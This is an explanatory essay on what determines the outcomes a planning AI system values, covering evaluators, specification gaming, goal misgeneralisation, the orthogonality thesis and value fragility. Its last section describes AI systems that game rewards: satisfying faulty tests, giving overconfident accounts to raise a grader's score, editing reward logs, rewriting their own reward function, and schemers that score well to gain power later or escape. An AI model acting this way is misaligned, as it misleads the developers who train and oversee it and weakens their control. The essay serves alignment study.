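# What determines which outcomes a planning AI system values

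## What it means for a planning system to value an outcome

A planning system is a computer program that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses among them by comparing those results. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, and some robots do too. Language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue it) do so more loosely when they write out a plan before carrying it out.

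Such a system cannot choose what to do from forecasts alone. A program that could foresee the result of every chess move would still need a standard that ranks winning above losing. The rules of chess supply that standard, but nobody has managed to write a complete one for most other tasks. Developers instead train the system towards the standard they want by rewarding behaviour they like, and the system may end up with a different one. How that happens is a central question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

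### The planning loop

*Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*, a series of forum posts by Simon Skade (writing as Towards_Keeperhood) from around the start of 2026, analyses goal-directed reasoning as a loop. One of the posts, *What Values May an AI Learn?*, uses an imaginary chatbot as an example. One component drafts a reply, another predicts how the user will respond, and a third scores the prediction. The chatbot sends the draft if the score is high; otherwise, the drafting component tries to find something better.

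A planning system values an outcome when its evaluator ranks that outcome high enough for the system to steer towards it. The evaluator is whatever part of the system ranks predicted outcomes as better or worse. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the evaluator is usually called the critic or value function. Skade therefore locates the system's goals in the critic. The other parts are the world model, which predicts what would follow from a plan, and plan search, which proposes plans and keeps the ones whose predicted outcomes score best. The search matters too, since the system cannot choose a plan that the search never proposed, but it looks for whatever the evaluator scores highly.

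AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, has all of these parts. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game. These serve as its world model because they determine exactly which position follows each move. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, along with a number *v* that estimates how the game will end, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. The search simulates continuations, favouring moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions with a high *v*. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)², where *z* is the actual result, and to bring the move probabilities closer to what the search recommended. The training target for *v*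 is only the game's result, so a win in twenty moves and a win in ninety both count as +1.

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, was not given the rules of the games it played. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained one function to predict the next internal state and the immediate reward from the current internal state and a candidate action, and another to estimate value and propose moves from an internal state. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games. The functions have different jobs and training targets, but training adjusts all their parameters together. The internal states have to support good predictions of reward, value and moves, but they don't have to resemble the real board. So even what MuZero can forecast depends on which predictions are scored in training.

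The Dreamer agents keep the parts further apart. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes three networks, each with its own training loss: a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a predicted state, and an actor that picks actions. The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences that the world model generates. The split is imperfect because the world model also predicts immediate reward. The trained agent acts by sampling from the actor without looking ahead, so the critic's estimates affect its behaviour only through what the actor learned from them earlier.

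Designers choose how much the evaluator can affect the forecasts. In the system that *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so learning what to value doesn't change the forecasts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which first learns its world model from video and actions, then learns its policy and reward model. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reproduces that design, with a reward component that takes the world model's internal representations as input, but not the other way around. It also includes a variant in which errors in reward prediction do adjust the world model.

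Some robot planners have no learned critic. The system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) receives an image of the desired result. It samples candidate action sequences, predicts where each would end, and measures the distance between each predicted end state and the goal image in a shared set of internal features. It repeats this process, sampling near the best candidates each time, then carries out only the first action of the best sequence and plans again. *RoboJEPA* (2026) also searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image. The same world model can be used for a new goal by giving it a new image. The score still depends on what the features capture. If they did not register a hairline crack in a cup, the planner would count a cracked cup in the right place as a success.

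### A worked example

A warehouse robot, for example, might have a choice of two routes. Its world model predicts that the robot will deliver 10 parcels and break none on the careful route, and deliver 14 and break 3 on the fast one.

An evaluator that counts only parcels scores the careful route at 10 and the fast route at 14, so the robot takes the fast one. If the evaluator also subtracts 2 for each breakage, the careful route still scores 10 but the fast route scores 14 − (2 × 3) = 8, so the robot takes the careful one. The world model makes the same forecasts in both cases, including the three breakages, but the parcel-counting evaluator gives the breakages no weight.

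Even if the evaluator gives breakages some weight, the robot may still take the fast route. If the evaluator subtracts *w* for each breakage, the fast route wins when 14 − 3*w* is greater than 10, that is, when *w* is below 4/3. A robot that subtracts 1 per breakage ranks an intact parcel above a broken one, other things equal, but it still takes the fast route (11 against 10). Knowing that a system values something therefore tells us rather little unless we also know how much it values that thing compared with the others at stake.

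### Intention, reward, evaluator and described goal

A firm is unlikely to choose the parcel-counting evaluator on purpose, but it could easily end up with one by accident. That accident is hard to describe when the word "goal" is used for four different things.

| | What it is | In the warehouse | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | What the designers want | Orders reach customers promptly and intact | Ideal specification |
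| Reward | The number that the training process gives to behaviour and uses to adjust the system | One point for each parcel scanned at the loading bay | Design specification; base objective |
| Learned evaluator | The ranking of predicted outcomes inside the system after training | Some way of scoring routes that earned many scans in training | Mesa-objective |
| Described goal | The goal that best fits what the system does | "It moves as many parcels as it can" | Behavioral objective; roughly, revealed specification |

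*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, uses the specification terms. In it, the revealed specification is the observed behaviour itself, and there is no separate term for the learned evaluator. The objective terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper on systems that learn to search for plans on their own.

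A system's reward differs from its designers' intention because the reward has to be something a computer can calculate. Rudner and Toner imagine a robot that should move a mug within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. Its designers might write a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The formula leaves out breakage, which is what they were worried about. Rudner and Toner also cite a boat-racing video game in which the learning system earned the most points by looping in a harbour and repeatedly setting the boat on fire, without ever finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) attributed such failures to a badly specified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm.

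People's beliefs about how to get what they want can also distort the reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. For example, a warehouse manager might reward a robot for staying inside painted lanes because she thinks lanes prevent collisions. The robot then earns that reward even in an empty hall, where there is nothing to collide with.

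The evaluator can also differ from the reward. Reward comes from the training process, outside the system, and Hubinger and colleagues stress that the finished system's output no longer depends on it directly. *Reward is not the optimization target* therefore treats reward as a force that shapes the network's computations, not as a measure of how good each outcome is. Several evaluators may have earned the same reward. Suppose the robot carried only books during training, and books survive a fall. The number of parcels scanned then equalled the number that arrived intact on every route. An evaluator that counts scanned parcels and one that also subtracts 2 per breakage would have ranked every route the same way, so nobody could tell them apart from the training record.

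In that warehouse, the parcel count is a proxy, a feature that accompanies the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere. The first crate of glassware takes the robot out of distribution, into a kind of situation that did not occur in training, and from then on the two evaluators can lead it to take different routes. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, the agent might head for the doors or, just as skilfully, for the red objects. Heading skilfully for the red objects would be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that was rewarded for the intended behaviour competently pursues some other goal out of distribution.

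An observer can also attribute a goal to the robot by watching its behaviour, which is a different sense of having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioral objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) would recover. By that definition, nearly anything has an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, for example, but it doesn't search for or rank outcomes; its designer did the searching. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page describes a less trivial case, in which simple reinforcement learning agents map each situation directly to an action and so push their surroundings towards certain states without explicitly representing a goal.

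This makes behaviour weak evidence about an evaluator when all the observed situations are alike. A visitor who had only watched the two robots carry books would describe them the same way, and would mispredict at least one of them when the glassware arrived. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish merely appearing to have a goal from having a mechanism that stores one.

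### How far the picture fits language models

*What Values May an AI Learn?* acknowledges that language models do not come with a world model, a search and an evaluator as separate components. During training, developers often use a second network to score a model's answers, but that network supplies reward and normally plays no part once the model is in use. A language model can, however, plan in its written reasoning. Asked to schedule a day's deliveries, it may draft a timetable, note that the second van would arrive after the shop closes, call that unacceptable and move the van to the morning. The same network writes the proposal, forecast, evaluation and revision. Experiments that examine networks' internal computations are needed to determine whether they also plan without writing the steps down.

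The loop describes what a language model does much better than it describes how the model is built. A researcher could not read the ranking off any single place in the network. The model might give a late delivery a lot of weight under one wording of the request and little under another, and the verdict it writes down may not be what determined its choice. The imaginary chatbot's critic also starts from scratch, whereas language models start by generalising from human reasoning in text, which Skade thinks probably contributes a good deal to their being mostly nice. Conclusions about what such a critic would learn therefore need further argument before they can be applied to language models.

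Developers can also build the planning loop around a language model. The agent in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2026) extracts facts from each finished episode and keeps those that help prediction. In later episodes, it uses these facts to propose actions, simulate the next state and estimate how good that state is, and it repeats this process to look several steps ahead. It improves only through the information in its prompt. People can inspect the evaluations in such a system, but the evaluations don't explain how the language model came to rate some states as better than others.

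Saying that any of these systems "values" an outcome describes its choices and implies nothing about experience. AlphaZero values winning in that its search steers towards positions with a high *v*, whether or not it feels anything. The word is useful because it helps predict behaviour in new conditions. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two flawless tic-tac-toe players, one that searches through possible continuations and one that looks up its moves in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searcher still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. We can predict the searcher's success by describing it as trying to win, but not from a list of its past moves. Likewise, when a language model writes that it cares about broken parcels, that sentence is one piece of its output, to be considered alongside the routes it picks when avoiding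 breakage means making fewer deliveries.

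## Why predicting many futures does not decide which are valued

A system can forecast the results of its actions in great detail and still rank those results by one or two features. Better forecasts do not necessarily lead to better rankings, mainly because the system learns to forecast and to rank from different evidence.

### What corrects a forecast and what corrects a ranking

Suppose the warehouse robot's world model predicts that a vase will survive a fall from the conveyor, but the vase breaks. The forecast doesn't match the camera image, and training can use the mismatch to adjust the model. After enough falls, the robot will predict breakage well, even if its designers never considered vases.

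The robot whose evaluator counts only parcels delivers 14 on the fast route and breaks 3 vases, exactly as its world model predicted, so there is no prediction error to learn from. If the designers give one point per scan, the reward is 14, as the evaluator estimated, so the reward doesn't correct the evaluator either. A better world model would let the robot predict which three vases will break, but the evaluator would still count only parcels.

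Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the general argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that questions about the environment have close to a single answer, and reality "hits back" at a system that gets it wrong. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, has no such check, because a ranking that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere produces no error during training. He concludes that a system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment does.

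The separation is easiest to see in the mathematics of an idealised agent. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe one with a belief distribution ξ over hypotheses ν about its environment, and a utility function *u* over histories of actions and observations. The value of a policy π is the utility that the agent expects from following it:

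V = E_ξ[*u* | do(π)]

After a history *h*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each hypothesis ν as ξ(ν | *h*) = ξ(ν)ν(*h*)/ξ(*h*). This formula doesn't include the utility function, so two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same history end up with the same beliefs, even if one's utility function rewards protecting vases and the other's rewards smashing them.

In practice, a critic is also a predictor. It estimates future reward, and training corrects it when the estimate is wrong. If the designers took off two points for each broken vase, the robot would soon rank the routes differently. But that correction can only be as good as the reward. World models also keep some errors, because observation corrects them only in situations the system encounters and only on the quantities that training scores. A robot that always takes the fast route may continue to predict the results of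 the careful route badly.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of this independence is the orthogonality thesis, from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. On his view, a highly intelligent agent could devote all its skill to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

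The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build.

The thesis therefore doesn't establish how likely any particular goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim about possibility and then using it as though it made hostile AI probable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more cautiously that making a system very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, so its developers shouldn't be extremely confident about its goals before they deploy it.

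*Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in three steps. First, superintelligent agents with almost any goals could exist, both as impractical mathematical ideals and as physical machines. Second, if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. Third, the same is then true of any superintelligence that people could build, directly or through other machines. This version does not establish which goals ordinary training is likely to produce.

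A system can also model what people want without valuing it. To predict complaints, the warehouse robot may need a detailed model of which breakages upset which customers, but that model affects its choice of route only if the evaluator uses it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) imagines a Go-playing system that correctly infers that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments. The system can register this fact and proceed anyway, because its only goal is to win at Go.

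### Ways in which valued outcomes can be narrow or distorted

An evaluator may leave out something that matters. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses the story to argue that nobody can write a complete list of human values. Even someone buying a household product cares about its price, safety, looks, reliability, bulk and how easy it is to get. People are also unaware of many of the values they rely on, so they can't put those values in a formula.

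An evaluator can also include all the right features but weigh them badly. The robot's evaluator subtracted only 1 per breakage, so the robot still took the fast route. Heylighen doubts that anyone could determine such weights precisely, and he points out that the criteria may not combine by simple addition.

Some evaluators give too little weight to the distant future. Reinforcement learning agents usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards, Σγᵏ*r*ₖ, where γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. A breakage 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.5% of what it would count for now if γ = 0.9, and about 60% if γ = 0.99. The world model may predict the breakage equally well in both cases. An evaluator can also leave out effects outside the robot's immediate surroundings, such as the lorries that the robot causes to queue in the street outside.

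Finally, an evaluator may track a record of the world instead of the world itself. Heylighen retells Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence built to maximise human happiness. It measures happiness by counting smiling faces, so it fills the universe with microscopic smileys. Yudkowsky likewise argues in *AGI Ruin* that nobody knows a function of a webcam's input that guarantees that the world outside the picture is safe. Very different worlds can produce the same image, just as a warehouse scanner gives the same reading for a full parcel and an empty box with the same label. A reward-seeker is the extreme case, because it aims for the reward itself.

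These faults may not show up in everyday use. Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the average absolute difference between the agent's utility and its designer's, over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. They first rescale both utility functions to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so that a change of units doesn't count as disagreement. By this measure, the parcel-counting robot is perfectly aligned with its designer while it carries only books, and becomes misaligned when the glassware arrives, although nothing inside it has changed.

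### Narrow values and harm

AlphaZero values only winning, but this narrow goal doesn't hurt anyone because AlphaZero can model only board positions and make only legal moves. Narrow values become dangerous when a system can affect things that its evaluator doesn't measure. The parcel-counting evaluator causes a warehouse to lose a few vases, but it might do serious harm if it ran a country's delivery network.

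Broad values aren't automatically safe either. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that values pleasure wherever in the universe it occurs. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the system would have reason to turn us into something that produces more of it.

Yudkowsky argues that human value is complex, meaning that no short description captures everything people care about. He also argues that it is fragile, meaning that a system that gets nearly all of it right but misses one part may still produce a future that people would find worthless. His essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that any future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the detail of human morals. Another of his essays, *In Praise of Boredom*, argues that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's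 expected value.

A powerful system without a sense of boredom might value endless repetition. Everitt and Hutter cite Yudkowsky's example of a universe in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of time. It has as much happiness as anyone could want, but most people find it repulsive because nothing in it varies or grows.

Complexity doesn't imply fragility, because a complex set of values can lose one part without losing most of its worth. The argument for fragility depends on strong optimisation, which pushes the world towards whatever scores highest and keeps nothing that the score omits. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* defines a value function as catastrophic for human value, relative to some threshold, if expected human value eventually falls below the threshold and stays there as optimising power grows. This must hold for every optimiser and every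 set of initial beliefs, which is a demanding condition. The definition also covers only what happens as power grows without limit, so it doesn't settle what a weaker system would do. A system that lacked boredom but made only small changes to a world that people already run might do little damage.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists fragility among the premises of the argument it examines. This premise matters a lot because if an AI with roughly human values would produce a roughly good future, developers could safely make some mistakes. Heylighen gives a reason to hope for this. Animals have many competing values, and an extreme course of action that satisfies one of them usually conflicts with others. But these conflicts make up for a missing value only when a remaining value happens to oppose the same extreme, and a universe of repeated bliss might satisfy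 nearly all the remaining values.

### Whether intelligence would correct the ranking

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. But a system could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to step outside a task and ask what is relevant. A Go program, for example, would be dangerous only if it thought of things beyond the board, such as bribing its opponent or preventing people from turning it off. Müller and Cannon ask why such a program would never also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they regard any line between the two kinds of thought as arbitrary.

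Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider anything that a person can, including the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to believe that. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that sparing humanity is better, other things being equal. The system also needs a standard for comparing its goal with another, and until its goal changes, that goal is the only standard it has.

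Häggström's reply fits the planning loop well. When the Go program's plan search begins to include bribes, it is proposing new kinds of action, and the world model is predicting new kinds of consequence. The same evaluator can still rank them, so it isn't arbitrary that the program's options widen while its goal stays the same. Yet Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal. People often don't know what their final goals are, which he thinks helps explain why they try out new ones. A trained network with many loosely connected preferences might resemble people in this respect, and Müller and Cannon's objection would then be stronger against it than against a fixed scoring rule.

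Another objection to the thesis is that moral knowledge motivates by itself. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers whether moral values are objective and an AI could discover and adopt them, because any rational agent might recognise them as binding. Häggström argues that this requires objective moral truths to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to learn them, and learning them to compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical of the combination, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, but he gives it some probability and grants that it would defeat most of his argument.

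Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even then. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. That would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it, because a strong enough desire might override a motivating belief, or a very intelligent system might never form the belief. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man could be brilliant at planning even if he is irrational. An AI might likewise lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths fully.

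*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if some moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, they would still rule out many combinations of goals and intelligence. Which side is right depends on whether a system could predict the world very well without that kind of moral understanding. Some people read others well and use that skill to cheat them, which suggests that a system could at least predict people without it.

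### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is more hopeful and does not assume any moral truths. It holds that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, because the world's structure makes them useful. An alien studying Earth, for example, would probably develop something like our concept of a tree. If the same is true of "harm" or "what the customer wants", human values may be easier to learn than Yudkowsky's point about complexity suggests. An evaluator that takes its input from a good world model could use the model's existing concept of harm instead of a hopelessly long definition in terms of atoms.

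The main reply is that the world's structure shapes the world model, whereas reward shapes the evaluator. A chatbot that predicts its users well probably represents both what is true and what they believe. Its evaluator could favour replies that match either one, and both rules are about equally simple. When users can't spot a mistake, they give higher ratings to replies that match their beliefs. Shared concepts therefore make the intended goal easier to learn, but they also make similar, wrong goals easier to learn. Concepts such as love and laughter may not carry over well, because they may depend on circuits in the human brain that a machine doesn't have.

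Still, if the hypothesis is true, good feedback could pick out the right concept from a modest number of candidates, which is far easier than building it from nothing. MIRI's Yudkowsky is more pessimistic in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that alignment, unlike general intelligence, has no simple core that training can find.

Language models have many of the relevant concepts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that a model given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible responded that it should not pursue this at all costs, and gave saving lives and preventing suffering as reasons. The paper contrasts this with a simple game-playing agent that may learn to collect keys for their own sake and neglect the chests they open. It argues that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake.

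The explanation is evidence of what the model knows, but a system that knew what people want without wanting it too could give the same explanation. The model's refusal is better evidence of what it values because it was a choice, although the model had nothing to lose by refusing in a written exchange. The paper accepts that some wrongly learned goals may escape detection, but claims that no known example comes close to the kind that would cause a catastrophe.

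### The implied preferences of predictive models

Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb values from human text along with knowledge. A language model writes by choosing likely continuations, and most of what people publish follows ordinary moral norms. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory won't propose using human flesh as raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes that a likely continuation.

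He also argues that no machine could score every possible answer with a utility function and pick the best. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 words. Something has to narrow the options first, and he says that in a language model this is a learned sense of relevance that already contains human values.

A planner needs some such guidance, but it doesn't have to be moral. AlphaZero faces far more continuations than it could ever examine, and it learned which ones to examine entirely from playing to win. Heylighen might answer that chess is a closed world, unlike the one that language models deal with. But the orthogonality thesis is about possible agents, so a well-behaved language model is not a counterexample to it. Heylighen's argument does support the claim that systems that become capable by learning from human text are likely to pick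 up human values on the way.

Some alignment researchers similarly argue that learning to predict text implies only shallow preferences. Before any other training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. One can treat this as a reward function that is broad, because it covers every context in the data, and dense, because there is a score for every token. The preferences it implies are shallow because they concern which token to produce in which context, and the model can satisfy them by producing that token, without first changing anything in the world.

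Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives much less specific feedback than prediction training. Suppose a coding agent writes 500 tokens and then receives a pass or a fail. That signal carries at most one bit of information, whereas prediction training on the same text would have graded 500 guesses. It also doesn't show how the agent passed. More internal goals will therefore fit the training record, including narrow ones such as getting the test program to print "pass". And since the reward comes only at the end, training strengthens whatever intermediate steps led to it, which can teach the agent to steer events towards distant results.

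Training by reward and training by imitation lie on a continuum. A designer who wants a robot to walk 100 metres could reward it only for arriving, or also for forward speed along the way. If she kept adding rewards until every movement had to match a recording of someone walking, the robot would be learning by imitation.

This claim seems right about how tightly each method constrains behaviour on the training data, but it is a less reliable guide to behaviour elsewhere. A model could in principle predict its training text almost perfectly and still pursue some other goal in new situations, although it is hard to see how gradual training would build such a goal without the model first losing accuracy. The claim's proponents have themselves asked for experiments to test it.

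A predictor with shallow preferences can still produce unsafe output. A good predictor can continue the words of a ruthless schemer as well as those of a kind nurse, and if a developer connects it to tools, it may carry out the schemer's plan. It can match a wide range of text without caring about anyone's welfare. Developers also usually follow prediction training with reinforcement learning, so the claim that a language model's preferences are shallow applies at most to the ones it starts out with.

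## What reward selects for during training

Reinforcement learning changes what a model tends to do by adjusting the parameters behind its past behaviour, based only on how well that behaviour scored. Anything inside the model that helped produce a high-scoring action can therefore gain influence, whether or not it matches what the developers wanted.

### The policy-gradient update

Many reinforcement learning methods, including common ones for language models, build on a rule known as the policy gradient. The policy π gives each possible action *a* in a situation *s* a probability π(*a* | *s*), which depends on the system's parameters θ. In a neural network, these are mostly the strengths of its connections. After the system acts and receives a reward *R*, training changes the parameters by

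Δθ = α*R* ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

Here α is a small step size, and ∇log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the log-probability of the action the system took. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

Suppose the warehouse robot's choice of route depends on a single parameter, and it takes the fast route with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient is then 1 − *p* after a fast trip and −*p* after a careful one. Let θ start at 0, so that *p* is 0.5, and let α be 0.1. A fast trip scans 14 parcels and adds 0.1 × 14 × 0.5 = 0.7 to θ, which raises *p* to about 67%. A careful trip scans 10 and subtracts 0.5. Averaged over both kinds of trip, the change is

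α*p*(1 − *p*)(14 − 10) = 0.1

On average, only the difference in reward matters. The calculation leaves out the three parcels that break on the fast route because breakage doesn't affect the reward.

The average change also depends on the factor *p*(1 − *p*). If the robot took the fast route only once in 1,000 trips, the average change would be about 0.0004, or 250 times smaller. If it never took that route, training could not strengthen the choice, however many points the route was worth.

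Most tasks involve a series of actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains that basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of a task, so without discounting, every token in a successful answer has the same return, including tokens that contributed nothing.

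In a large network, many computations can push towards the same action. One part of the robot's network might respond to the expected number of scans, another to the length of the route, and another to whether the robot in front is going the same way. If all three favoured the fast route, the 14 points would strengthen all three. Over many trips, the computations that most reliably push towards high-scoring actions gain the most influence, so a proxy can gain as much influence as the intended goal.

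### Whether training produces reward-seekers

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner uses this mechanism to argue against the common assumption that a system trained by reward will end up wanting reward. By his definition, a system optimises reward if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without the reward.

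Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its computations are mostly about rubbish, so the updates strengthen its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and bin it. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could seize the button, but it would judge that plan by the preferences it already has, and pressing a button doesn't put rubbish in the bin. The robot would also have another reason not to seize the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

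Turner argues that training can select the systems that get the most reward without selecting the ones that want it, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin scores as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim in life. Some theorems show that reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the most reward, but they typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action, including pressing the reward button.

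*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model happens to explore first can determine the solution it settles on.

Others think Turner's conclusion covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records the writer Gwern Branwen's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay was about policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. MuZero does plan, and it searches for moves that lead to high predicted reward and value, so some form of reward is its target by design. But that target is a learned prediction, so if someone changed the scoring rule after training ended, MuZero would keep pursuing the old score.

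Language models raise a different problem for Turner's argument, which assumed that a system has no thoughts about reward early in training, so there are none for training to strengthen. A language model has already learned about graders, test suites and reward functions from its training text. If it reasons that the grader will probably check a certain case, handles that case and scores well, the update strengthens that way of reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doubts that ordinary training will produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a version of Claude, stage by stage, into rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of trials.

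Turner is right that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. It depends on which computations a system already has and which ones earn the most reward. Language models start with more of the computations relevant to reward-seeking than Turner's robot did.

### Placing a motivation on a causal graph

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris compare the possible results of training. They treat an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. Training gives more influence to the patterns whose actions score well. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about a particular outcome, which can be as large as long-term power or as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term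 to predict what a system does, without claiming that the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades its answers. In simplified form, the causes run like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → whatever that power can achieve

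A motivation has "influence in deployment" if it still shapes the system's behaviour once people put the system to use. To place a motivation on the graph, one identifies its target and works out whether pursuing that target competently would also increase the motivation's influence in deployment. The target doesn't have to be influence itself, as long as it is closely enough connected to influence.

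The connection can depend on what the system can do. For example, a system might be motivated to see high reward numbers in the log files. The reward determines the numbers in the log, but editing the log doesn't change the reward that training uses. If the system can edit the file, it will do so and gain no influence. Otherwise, its best option is to pass the tests, and training then strengthens the motivation.

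Suppose a programming task has ten tests worth one point each, but one of them mistakenly requires an incorrect answer. A reward model adds 2 points for an honest account of the code and 3 for an overconfident one.

| Motivation | Reward | Why it gets that score | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: write correct code and describe it honestly | 9 + 2 = 11 | It fails the faulty test and admits doubts | Much the same as in training |
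| Reward-seeker | 10 + 3 = 13 | It aims at the reward itself | It may act as though it were still in training |
| Schemer with a long-term aim | 10 + 3 = 13 | It needs a high score to gain influence later | It tries to gain power when it safely can |
| Mixture: satisfy every test and sound confident | 10 + 3 = 13 | Each habit earns points where it applies | It depends heavily on the habits |

The three motivations that score 13 produce the same behaviour on this task, so the reward can't select among them. They could still lead to very different behaviour after training.

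Reward-seekers are one kind of what Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seekers, which aim for influence in deployment or for one of its close causes. Redwood Research describes one variety that cares only about the return on its current action and another that wants to be deployed, even if that means getting less reward. A developer could tell some of these apart with an "honest test", which truthfully offers the system control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A simple reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, while a system that wanted deployment would decline because accepting might persuade the developers not to release it.

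A schemer wants something that it can get only after training has selected it. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It scores well because a high score leads to deployment, which leads to power it can use to make paperclips. Almost any other long-term aim would give it the same reason to score well, so the training record gives very little evidence about which aim it has.

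Training can also select against scheming. A schemer might mistake a test for a real chance to escape, and training could then remove the motivation that led it to try. A schemer also needs some computation for giving up reward when reward stops serving its larger aim. If that situation never arises in training, the computation may degrade from disuse, leaving a model that only seeks reward.

A mixture combines smaller motivations, each of which applies in some contexts. For example, a habit of satisfying faulty tests affects behavior only when a test is faulty, so it only has to correlate with reward in those cases. Anthropic researchers have produced a model that is motivated to exploit the reward in coding tasks but behaves as intended in chat. Such habits do poorly on a new kind of task that fits none of them, and training on that task is more likely to strengthen a general motivation.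 But if developers reuse a handful of reward functions, one habit for each may be enough to do well.

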